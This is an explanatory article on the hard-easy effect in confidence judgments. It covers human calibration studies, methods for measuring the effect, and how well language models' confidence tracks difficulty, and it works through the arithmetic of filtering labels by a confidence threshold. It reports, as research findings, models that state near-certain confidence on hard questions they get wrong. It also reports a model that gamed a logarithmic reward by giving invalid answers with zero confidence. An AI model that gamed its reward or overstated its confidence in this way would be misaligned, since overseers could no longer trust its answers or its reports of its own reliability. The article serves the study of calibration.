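Random error can also produce the hard-easy effect, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued, because it can only lower confidence ratings at the top of the scale and only raise them at the bottom.

Juslin and colleagues estimated from almost 40,000 responses that this error has a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, they raise the average confidence of somebody who is purely guessing by the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 6 points, and lower that of somebody who is certain to be right by the same amount. A judge with no other fault is therefore about 6 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 6 points underconfident on the easiest. In the researchers' model, the slope of overconfidence on accuracy is −0.22.

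Merkle, Winston Sieck and Trisha Van Zandt disputed what this estimate means. They showed that the error term in such a model can absorb several systematic biases, so subtracting it may remove part of a real effect. Olsson, Juslin and Winman replied in *The role of random error in confidence judgment* (2008). According to Merkle, both sides remarked that the estimate was surprisingly large.

Assessing a filter doesn't require settling this dispute. Errors at the ends of the scale are part of the confidence values the filter will receive, and they will recur in the next batch. Correcting for them makes sense for a psychologist who wants to know what people privately believe, but it would make the filter look better than it is. Luck in the accuracy score, however, won't recur, so any useful estimate has to remove it.

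### What is left of the effect

To remove the luck, Juslin and colleagues used a method from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*. They split the questions in each study into two halves and used one half to measure accuracy and the other to measure overconfidence, so that luck in one half doesn't affect the score in the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the calculation. The table shows the slope of overconfidence on accuracy before and after each correction, with 95% intervals, and the implied β (the slope plus 1).

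| Studies | Correction | Slope | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 samples of selected questions | none | −0.72 ± 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 35 samples of random questions | none | −0.53 ± 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 17 of the random samples, from the researchers' own laboratory | none | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Same 17 | scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Same 17 | luck in accuracy | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Same 17 | both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 0.80 |

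For a filter, the relevant correction is for luck alone. It leaves a slope of −0.42, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.15, so a fair amount of the effect remains. The interval is probably a little too narrow because each study enters the analysis twice. Splitting the questions removes a false effect but also weakens a real one, because the half that measures accuracy still contains luck. If four fifths of the variance in measured accuracy is real, a true slope of −0.50 will be measured as −0.40.

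Even with both corrections, the result is less decisive than it seems, because the interval of −0.20 ± 0.27 includes −0.47 as well as zero. Juslin and colleagues themselves advise caution, since each correction rests on assumptions and the errors can accumulate.

Defenders of the overconfidence finding had argued that random questions only appear to remove overconfidence because they are easier. Griffin and Tversky drew random questions about American states and still found overconfidence, but people got only 68% of them right on one topic and about half on the other two. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) also responded to the critics, but Juslin and colleagues count it among the studies that found overconfidence by using difficult questions. The critics answer that overconfidence is expected at that level of difficulty for purely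 statistical reasons, and that by the same logic a series of very easy tests would prove that people are biased towards underconfidence. They looked for a study with random questions, more than 75% right answers and significant overconfidence, and found none.

They also compared selected and random questions at equal difficulty. In hard sets averaging 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones. So how researchers choose questions affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but the random sets still showed some overconfidence.

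Some overconfidence remains even with better controls. Budescu (1997) compared people's answers with those of a model judge who was perfectly calibrated apart from random error, and found clear overconfidence beyond what the error could produce. Klayman and colleagues found little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when people gave a range they thought contained the answer. Overconfidence also varied by subject area, but not with difficulty. According to Juslin and colleagues, the result for difficulty rested on eight topics, which is few for detecting a moderate slope.

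An experiment in *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) suggests that some of the bias comes from the person judging. People usually choose between two answers, say Stratford and London as Shakespeare's birthplace, and then say how sure they are. In one version of the task, people chose, then saw the question again with only one of the answers and gave the probability that it was true, and then did the same for the other answer. This reduced both confidence and overconfidence. Random error and a poor choice of questions alone would not obviously explain the reduction.

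The critics have shown that a calibrated judge can produce the hard-easy pattern and that the classic studies exaggerate its size. The replies show that some of the overconfidence is real, but most don't test whether it grows with difficulty. The better evidence on that point comes from studies that didn't use the participants' answers to determine which items were hard, such as Oskamp's experiment with patient profiles.

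### A measurement procedure

The sample should come from the items that the filter will process. Juslin and colleagues counted a set of questions as representative only if the researchers had drawn it at random from a population they had already defined, such as all German cities above a certain size. A team can do the same with its unlabelled data. If hard items are rare, the team can oversample them, provided it records by how much and weights them back down when it calculates figures for the whole set.

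The team then needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers under assessment. There are several, and each can go wrong in its own way:

- **Other judges' accuracy.** This is often the best choice if the items have known answers. Published norms can supply it, such as *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* (2024). The other judges shouldn't share too many blind spots with the one being assessed, as two versions of the same model might.
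- **Held-out answers.** The judge's accuracy on half of the items in a topic can show how hard that topic is, and the other half can be used for scoring. Asking the same question again is not a substitute. A judge who repeats the same mistake every time would put the item in the hard group by getting it wrong, which is the circularity that the split is meant to avoid.
- **Expert ratings or recorded features.** An expert can rate the items before anybody answers them, or the team can use something like the length of a program or the published rating of a chess puzzle. These are independent of the answers, but they may have little to do with what this particular judge finds hard.
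- **Agreement between judges.** This needs no answer key, which makes it tempting. But *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level* (2025) describes how answers that most people share attract high confidence even when they are wrong. Sorting by agreement would put such questions in the easy group and hide the confident errors there.

When different judges have answered different items, a raw share of right answers mixes up hard items with weak judges. *Item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing, separates the two. In the version that *An IRT forecasting model* adapts to forecasts, the probability that person *i* gets item *j* right is

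P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the person's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. Somebody whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. A two-choice question therefore needs an extra term for guessing, since even somebody who knows nothing is right half the time. The team should estimate bⱼ without using the answers of the judge it is assessing.

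Once the groups are fixed, the team calculates mean confidence and accuracy in each from the judge's own answers. With an easy and a hard group, the slope is

β = (confidence on easy items − confidence on hard items) / (accuracy on easy items − accuracy on hard items).

This avoids the weakening caused by plotting against measured accuracy, because luck in the judge's answers no longer determines which items count as hard. If accuracy is nearly the same in both groups, the ratio is meaningless and the team needs a better measure of difficulty. Three or more groups are better than two. Merkle notes that comparisons of only two tests have sometimes shown the hard-easy effect in reverse.

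The next step is a calibration plot for each group, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical one. One curve for all items together is not enough. The Russian norms report a marked hard-easy effect from such a curve, but it sorts answers by confidence, so a point at 90% mixes hard questions with easy ones. In separate plots, the effect appears as a lower curve for the hard group, and the distance between the curves at 90% shows how much worse the hard labels are at that confidence. If there are too few labels for separate curves, a logistic regression can pool them:

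log-odds of being right = k₀ + k₁ × log-odds of confidence + k₂ × difficulty.

A perfectly calibrated judge has k₀ = 0, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. A negative k₂ means that, at the same stated confidence, harder items are more likely to be wrong. A confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the team has to lower it slightly first.

Discrimination needs its own column in the results, next to accuracy. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, warn that guessing distorts the usual measures. Suppose a judge either knows the answer and says 100%, or guesses between two options and says 50%. This judge is perfectly calibrated and always knows when it is guessing. If it knows 80% of the answers in the easy group, it gets 90% right there and its AUROC is 0.94. If it knows 20% in the hard group, it gets 60% right and its AUROC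 is 0.67. AUROC falls because more of the right answers on hard items are lucky guesses, which no confidence value could separate from the wrong guesses. The lower figure is still the right one for predicting what a filter will do, but it doesn't show that the judge has become worse at recognising when it doesn't know. Rahnev (2025) notes that task performance is the most studied distorting influence on such measures.

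Repeating the analysis for individual annotators and subject areas is also worthwhile if there are enough labels. Klayman and colleagues found stable differences between people. So did *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a joint study by two research teams that had agreed on the critical tests in advance. It gave 942 American adults tasks on which performance was ostensibly random, so that differences in skill couldn't be mistaken for differences in overconfidence. People's confidence was still related across tasks.

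Finally, every overconfidence score needs a confidence interval. For each label, the team subtracts 1 from the stated confidence if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the mean of these differences. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of labels. If several annotators labelled the same items, their errors are related, so the team should calculate the interval by resampling whole items instead of single labels.

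The number of labels to check depends on how wide an interval the team can accept. Most of the uncertainty comes from accuracy, so with *n* labels and 75% of them right, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n). A 5-point margin requires n = 288, or about 300 checked labels per group and 900 for three groups. With 50 labels per group, the margin is 12 points, which is larger than the average overconfidence in Juslin and colleagues' selected samples.

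The number of labels also affects how precisely the team can estimate the slope, β. Suppose accuracy is 90% on easy items and 60% on hard ones, while confidence is 90% and 75%, so β is 0.5. With 300 labels in each group, the uncertainty in accuracy alone gives a range for β of about 0.41 to 0.64. With 50 in each, the range is about 0.33 to 1.06, which is too wide to distinguish a strong hard-easy effect from none. The team also needs a separate sample of labels above the threshold. If only one hard item in five reaches 90% confidence, the judge has to label about 1,500 hard items to get 300 that pass, but people need to check only those 300.

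## What to expect from language models

Most language models state high confidence on almost any question, so they tend to be overconfident, especially on hard ones. Some are also underconfident on easy questions, as people are. The size of the effect depends on the model, its training, and what a team uses as the confidence value.

### Four confidence signals

A language model writes one *token* at a time (a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *answer probability* is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters and divided each by their sum. If A to D get 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and other tokens share the rest, the confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. For longer answers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues,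 2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The answer probability takes almost no extra computation, but it is much less informative if the model reasons in writing first. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model is almost certain to write C next, even if the reasoning was weak.

*Stated confidence* is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls this an explicit measure. With implicit measures, an observer infers the model's uncertainty. In Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the stated values from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of answer probabilities. Many labels therefore have a stated confidence of exactly 90% or 95%, and a small change in the threshold can keep or drop all of them at once.

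*Agreement* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. One version samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers match. Another rewords the question. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) put each problem in seven equivalent forms and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers matched. One model correctly answered a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the other models in the study got wrong. Across the seven new forms, however, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs matched. Measuring agreement doesn't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, because the wrong answers all match.

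The remaining signal comes from a *classifier trained on internal activations*, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, converts a weighted sum of the activations to a probability that the answer is right. The weights have to be fitted using questions with known answers.

Outsiders can get stated confidence and agreement from any closed model, although measuring agreement multiplies the cost by the number of samples. The availability of answer probabilities depends on the provider. When Michael and colleagues ran their tests, they could get the five most probable tokens for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, but no probabilities for its reasoning model o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, but they can train a second model to read each question and answer and predict whether the answer is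 right, which Damani and colleagues also tried.

### How post-training affects confidence

Most of the evidence on models uses the *expected calibration error*. This is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bands of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. It equals the overconfidence score if confidence is too high in every band, but because the gaps are absolute, the error alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

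In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were often poorly calibrated. Early results for large language models were more encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models judge their own answers as true or false, and found that the probability a model gave to "true" was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right. But these models then go through *post-training*, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that this stage often makes calibration worse.

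Training could plausibly make language models overconfident. If people give higher ratings to answers that sound sure, training on those ratings rewards sounding sure. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward does nothing to discourage overconfidence.

Damani and colleagues found an extreme case of this in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with the usual reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, where it got between 12% and 91% right. On every set, its calibration error equaled its error rate, give or take rounding: 0.88 where it was right 12% of the time and 0.09 where it was right 91% of the time.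 Stating about 100% confidence on every question would produce this pattern, which corresponds to a β of zero. Its AUROC was 0.50 on every set, no better than chance. Testing only on the easiest set would have made its calibration look respectable.

Post-training seems to harm the calibration of answer probabilities more than that of stated confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others found that stated confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Michael and colleagues also found slightly lower calibration errors for stated confidence in most of their comparisons, which covered GPT-4o and two Llama models. Since then, companies have released reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and researchers have begun to train models to state calibrated confidence.

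### From school questions to expert questions

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models using difficulty levels that don't depend on the models' answers. The models got multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who had a PhD or were working towards one. The researchers asked for confidence in two ways. With the usual prompt, the model answered each question and stated its confidence. With the other, it saw ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. The table averages the three subjects and takes accuracy from the usual prompt.

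| Model | Level | Share right | Calibration error, asked with the answer | Calibration error, asked without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High school | 82% | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | College | 74% | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Expert | 49% | 37 | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | High school | 72% | 17 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | College | 66% | 21 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert | 40% | 43 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school | 66% | 25 | 16 |
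| Claude 3 Sonnet | College | 64% | 26 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert | 36% | 49 | 16 |

With the usual prompt, overconfidence grew steeply with difficulty because confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o got 79% of the high-school chemistry questions right and 35% of the expert ones. If its confidence was too high at every difficulty level, the calibration errors imply that mean confidence fell only from about 92% to 84%. That gives a β of about 0.18, compared with roughly 0.43 for the people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. Xu and colleagues also conclude that models respond less to difficulty than people do. In high-school and college biology, where the models got 87% to 96% right, their calibration errors were below 5 points, so they showed little sign of underconfidence on easy questions.

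Asking models for their confidence without also asking for an answer cut calibration errors on expert questions by more than half, but often raised them on easy questions. On college biology, the error rose from 1 point to 17 for Llama and from 4 to 17 for Claude. Both models got about 90% right, so their confidence can't have been too high by more than about 10 points, and most of the error must be underconfidence. Xu and colleagues report that the new prompt reduced GPT-4o's error by an average of 58%, but they appear to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. The results for individual subjects give 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude.

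A filter can't use an estimate for ten questions at a time to decide which of the ten labels to keep, but the estimate may still be useful as a warning about the whole batch. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o got 31% right with a mean stated confidence of 87%. When it estimated its score without answering, it predicted 25% and got 36%.

The wording of a prompt can also shift confidence. The models gave higher estimates when told to act as an expert and lower ones when told to act as a layman, but they answered about equally well. A labelling prompt that begins "You are an expert" may therefore push more labels over the threshold without making them more accurate.

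### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave five tasks to both people and chatbots. The table covers the three that tested recognition or knowledge. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage that the person or chatbot estimated afterwards.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
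|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what a quick sketch shows | 62 / 64 | 63 / 80 | 5 / 72 | not tested | not tested |
| Two-choice trivia about numbers | 52 / 44 | 63 / 78 | 45 / 75 | 73 / 68 | 60 / 62 |
| Two-choice questions about one university | 52 / 56 | 54 / 76 | 56 / 67 | 64 / 68 | 47 / 58 |

Gemini's estimates of its own scores stayed between 67% and 75%, while its actual scores ranged from 5% to 56%. On average, it recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Claude Sonnet was slightly underconfident on the trivia and slightly overconfident on the university questions, where its scores were lower. That fits the hard-easy effect, but the tasks differed in many ways besides difficulty, and the researchers used newer versions of some models for the last task.

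People's estimates for the sketches were more accurate after the task than before it, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's were less accurate. ChatGPT predicted 13 right out of 20 beforehand, close to its actual score of 12.5, then estimated 16 afterwards. As in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, producing answers seems to have raised the models' confidence in them.

The chatbots were better calibrated when forecasting. ChatGPT predicted the winners of 66% of American football games and estimated its accuracy at 67%. Gemini predicted 6.13 of nine Oscar winners on average and estimated the same number. An earlier version of Gemini, then called Bard, overestimated its football accuracy by about 9 percentage points. People have also sometimes been well calibrated about future events.

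These estimates cover whole sets of questions, but Cash and colleagues also collected confidence in each answer. How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied a great deal by task. AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 for both people and models on the sketches. On the trivia, it was 0.50 for people and between 0.48 and 0.65 for the models, and on the university questions neither people nor models exceeded 0.58. Filtering those answers by confidence would have achieved little.

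People and models were sometimes overconfident about the same items. On the sketches, people's overconfidence for each word correlated with ChatGPT's at 0.91. On the trivia, people's overconfidence did not correlate significantly with any model's, but most pairs of models were overconfident about the same questions. Two models that agree may therefore be making the same mistake, and a human check is only sometimes independent of the model.

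### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to try to stump the best models. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than the ordinary calibration error does.

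OpenAI's o1 had the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at launch, answering 8.3% of questions correctly, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*, a second-hand summary, reports calibration errors of 89% for GPT-4o and above 70% for reasoning models. When almost every answer is wrong, the calibration error is close to the model's confidence, so GPT-4o must have stated confidence of about 90% or more on most questions.

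Accuracy on the exam has since risen, with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reaching 48.4% by February 2026, against about 90% for human experts in their own fields. Higher accuracy alone should reduce calibration error. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer has a gap of 82 points if it gets 8% right and 42 points if it gets 48% right, though its confidence is no more informative in the second case. A fall in calibration error on this exam therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to identify hard questions. The original figures also exaggerate how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because the organisers chose questions that models would get wrong.

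### Which models become underconfident on easy questions

A model may be overconfident by about the same amount at every level of difficulty. It may be more overconfident on harder questions but never underconfident. Or it may be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A model that always states 100% confidence fits the second pattern, because its overconfidence score equals its error rate.

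Michael and colleagues found both growing overconfidence and the full crossover. The table gives the accuracy of five of their eleven models and an overconfidence score based on the models' stated confidence. The tests are logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam (LSAT), true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), reading comprehension (SAT) and school science (SciQ).

| Model | LSAT logic | BoolQ | SAT reading | SciQ |
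|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34%, +55 | 69%, +17 | 84%, +2 | 91%, +3 |
| GPT-4o | 36%, +50 | 85%, +8 | 93%, −14 | 97%, −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45%, +26 | 84%, +8 | 99%, −16 | 97%, −5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97%, +1 | 85%, +14 | 99%, −6 | 98%, −2 |
| o3 | 97%, −15 | 86%, −3 | 98%, −22 | 98%, −15 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was overconfident on all four tests, and far more so on the logic puzzles. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were overconfident on harder tests and underconfident on easier ones. They switched somewhere between 85% and 93% correct, higher than the 75% to 80% typical of people. The reasoning model o3 was underconfident on all four tests, but all four were easy for it. On another test, models rated answers supplied by someone else. Of those answers, 52% were right, and o3's mean confidence was 54%.

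Results for one model are a poor guide to its successor. On that test of supplied answers, mean confidence was 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which was overconfident by 44 points. A team that uses a model to check existing labels, rather than to produce new ones, would be relying on this kind of judgment.

Difficulty isn't the only thing that varies between these tests. LifeEval, the test of predicted lifespans, is better controlled because only the person's details and the permitted margin of error change. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, and subtracting that slope from 1 gives roughly β. On average, β was 0.83 for the five reasoning models and 0.27 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a β of almost exactly zero, so its confidence barely changed whether it had to be right to within one year or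 twenty. DeepSeek-R1, with a β of 0.95, came closest to being equally overconfident at every level of difficulty. Its overconfidence averaged about 3 points.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since the true probabilities are taken from public life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 review the written reasoning, and it found clear use of specific values from such tables in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of answers from o3. o3's β dropped from 0.81 to 0.59 on the 36 questions with no sign of memorised values. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the most convincing case of an advantage without memorised values, since only one of its 751 answers showed clear use of the tables and its β was still 0.82.

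But Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also 39 points overconfident on the logic puzzles. The difference may be that a LifeEval question's difficulty is clear from its wording. Guessing an age at death to within one year is obviously harder than guessing it to within twenty. In a logic puzzle, the model has to notice that its own reasoning has gone wrong. Labelling errors are probably more often like those in the logic puzzles, so a good result on a test like LifeEval is weak evidence of how a filter will perform.

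A model's own difficulty ratings don't solve the problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, found that the models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy.

The newest models Michael and colleagues tested date from 2025. These patterns may not hold for later models, so a team using one should check for them by testing its own model on its own items.

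### Whether other signals follow difficulty better

A model's stated confidence can be so uniformly high that filtering by it removes almost nothing. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which used questions from the Chinese nursing licence exam, GPT-4o gave 232 of its 237 answers a confidence score of at least 8, including 67 of its 71 wrong answers. Keeping only those 232 answers would have reduced the error rate from 30% to 29%.

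Answer probabilities are usually too high as well, but they can separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 questions from American medical exams. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 across models, whether or not the answers were right. Typical answer probabilities were just as high, from 93% to 100%, but they varied more and were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

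This advantage isn't dependable. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues with the usual reward, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones, and filtering on answer probability would have made the labels worse. Answer probability was also badly calibrated on both sets, with errors of 0.36 and 0.85.

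Agreement follows difficulty more closely. Bao and colleagues measured the difficulty of 1,000 competition maths problems by the share of models that got each one wrong, excluding the model whose confidence they were assessing. The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and difficulty, averaged over the two sets of problems, first for all answers and then for correct answers only.

| Signal of uncertainty | All answers | Right answers only |
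|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Disagreement across repeated samples | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Length of the written solution | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The researchers could compute the two measures of disagreement for only some of the models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the large gap between the first three signals and the last suggests that teams with access only to a closed model lose less than they might expect, since they can usually measure agreement and solution length.

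The column for right answers matters for filtering because a signal that tracks difficulty even when the model is right gives lower confidence to correct labels on hard problems, so a filter will tend to drop them. A correlation also doesn't measure calibration, so a team would still have to work out what level of agreement corresponds to a 90% chance of being right, and whether that level is the same for easy and hard items.

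Bao and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with ratings derived from people and found correlations of only 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on the other. Grouping problems by how hard people find them may therefore poorly reflect how hard they are for a model.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts too. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

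R = y − (q − y)².

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, so the best policy is to state the true probability. It then equals *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.20 if it states 100%.

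A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but it is so severe that a model can score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by honestly attempting a hard question. When the researchers trained a model with this penalty on a guessing game, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero. Trained with the Brier score instead, the model got 34% right. The logarithmic version didn't collapse on HotpotQA, so the danger depends on the task.

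The new reward cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%. The improvement held on harder questions of the same kind. When the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed for an answer, accuracy fell to 44%, but the calibration error was only 0.08 and AUROC was 0.80.

The results on unfamiliar tasks are more mixed. The table gives them in order of accuracy for models trained only on HotpotQA.

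| Questions | Share right, new reward | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, new reward | AUROC, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
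| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The new reward reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised AUROC on every set, from 0.50 to between 0.55 and 0.74. The remaining error is smallest on sets of middling difficulty and larger on the hardest and easiest, as a hard-easy effect would produce. Most of it must be overconfidence on SimpleQA, where only 12% of the answers were right, and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, where 91% were. If the errors on each set all go in one direction, mean confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, which gives a β of 0.19. If they partly cancel, β could be as high as 0.72. Either way, the model went from near-certainty about everything to overconfidence on hard unfamiliar tasks and underconfidence on easy ones.

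Other small models improved similarly. The average error on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2 7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. Prompting a conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.46 to 0.39. Training on maths instead of HotpotQA transferred less well to obscure facts, with an error of 0.54 on SimpleQA.

Separate classifiers did worse on unfamiliar tasks than training with the new reward. A second language model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right, had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. The error of a linear probe on the activations rose from 0.10 to 0.38. On CommonsenseQA, the probe's error was 0.81 even though 91% of the answers were right, so its confidence must have been very low.

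## Working out what a threshold keeps and drops

How many hard labels a filter keeps depends on more than the slope β. In a constructed example with 10,000 items, we can count every label that passes and every error among them.

### The judge and the items

The 10,000 items, 7,000 easy and 3,000 hard, are questions with two possible answers. For each item, the judge gets evidence favouring one answer and chooses that answer. The evidence is a number x, positive if it favours the right answer and negative if it favours the wrong one. The judge knows the strength of the evidence, |x|, but not whether it favours the right answer.

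Within each group, x is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean d/2, where d is 2.5 for easy items and 0.5 for hard ones. The judge is right whenever x is above zero, which happens on 89.4% of easy items and 59.9% of hard ones.

To turn evidence into a probability, we compare how often evidence of a given strength points the right way and the wrong way. For these bell curves, the ratio is

exp(−(|x| − d/2)²/2) / exp(−(|x| + d/2)²/2) = exp(d|x|),

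so the true chance of being right is 1/(1 + exp(−d|x|)). Calculating it requires d. This judge can't tell hard items from easy ones, so it treats every item as if d were 1.5 and states

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5|x|)).

Its mean confidence is 82.8% on easy items and 73.9% on hard ones, so it is underconfident by 6.6 points on easy items and overconfident by 14.0 points on hard ones. β is about 0.30, close to the average of 0.27 for chat models on LifeEval. The hard-easy effect is somewhat stronger than in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, where β was about 0.43.

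### What passes

If the team sets the threshold at 90.5%, this judge's labels pass when |x| is at least 1.5. An easy label passes and is right when x is 1.5 or more, which happens 40.1% of the time. It passes and is wrong when x is −1.5 or less, which happens 0.3% of the time. A hard label passes and is right 10.6% of the time, and passes and is wrong 4.0% of the time. The filter therefore keeps about 2,830 easy labels, 21 of them wrong, and 437 hard labels, 120 of them wrong.

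Filtering lowers the error rate, the usual measure of success, from 19.4% to 4.3%. It also reduces hard items from 30% of the data to 13%, but they still account for about 85% of the remaining errors. The labels kept for hard items are right only 72.5% of the time, though each has a confidence of at least 90.5%.

The table shows what happens at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Easy labels kept (wrong) | Hard labels kept (wrong) | Error rate | Hard share of labels | Hard share of errors |
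|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 (740) | 3,000 (1,204) | 19.4% | 30% | 62% |
| 81.8% | 4,277 (86) | 997 (317) | 7.6% | 19% | 79% |
| 90.5% | 2,830 (21) | 437 (120) | 4.3% | 13% | 85% |
| 95.3% | 1,590 (4) | 157 (37) | 2.3% | 9% | 90% |

Raising the threshold removes errors from both groups, but much faster from the easy group than from the hard one. As the filter gets stricter, the remaining errors become more concentrated in the part of the data with the fewest labels.

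### Why an overall calibration check misses the problem

A careful team would check the judge's calibration before trusting the threshold. Here is what it would find, with and without separating the groups.

| Stated confidence | Share right, all items | Share right, easy | Share right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| 81.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 62.2% |
| 90.5% | 91.0% | 97.7% | 67.9% |
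| 95.3% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 73.1% |

Over all items, confidence and accuracy differ by no more than one percentage point, which is too small a gap to detect by checking a few hundred labels. At a confidence of 90.5%, about 77% of the labels are easy, and 97.7% of those are correct. The other 23% are hard, and 67.9% of those are correct. Overall, 91.0% of the labels at that confidence are correct.

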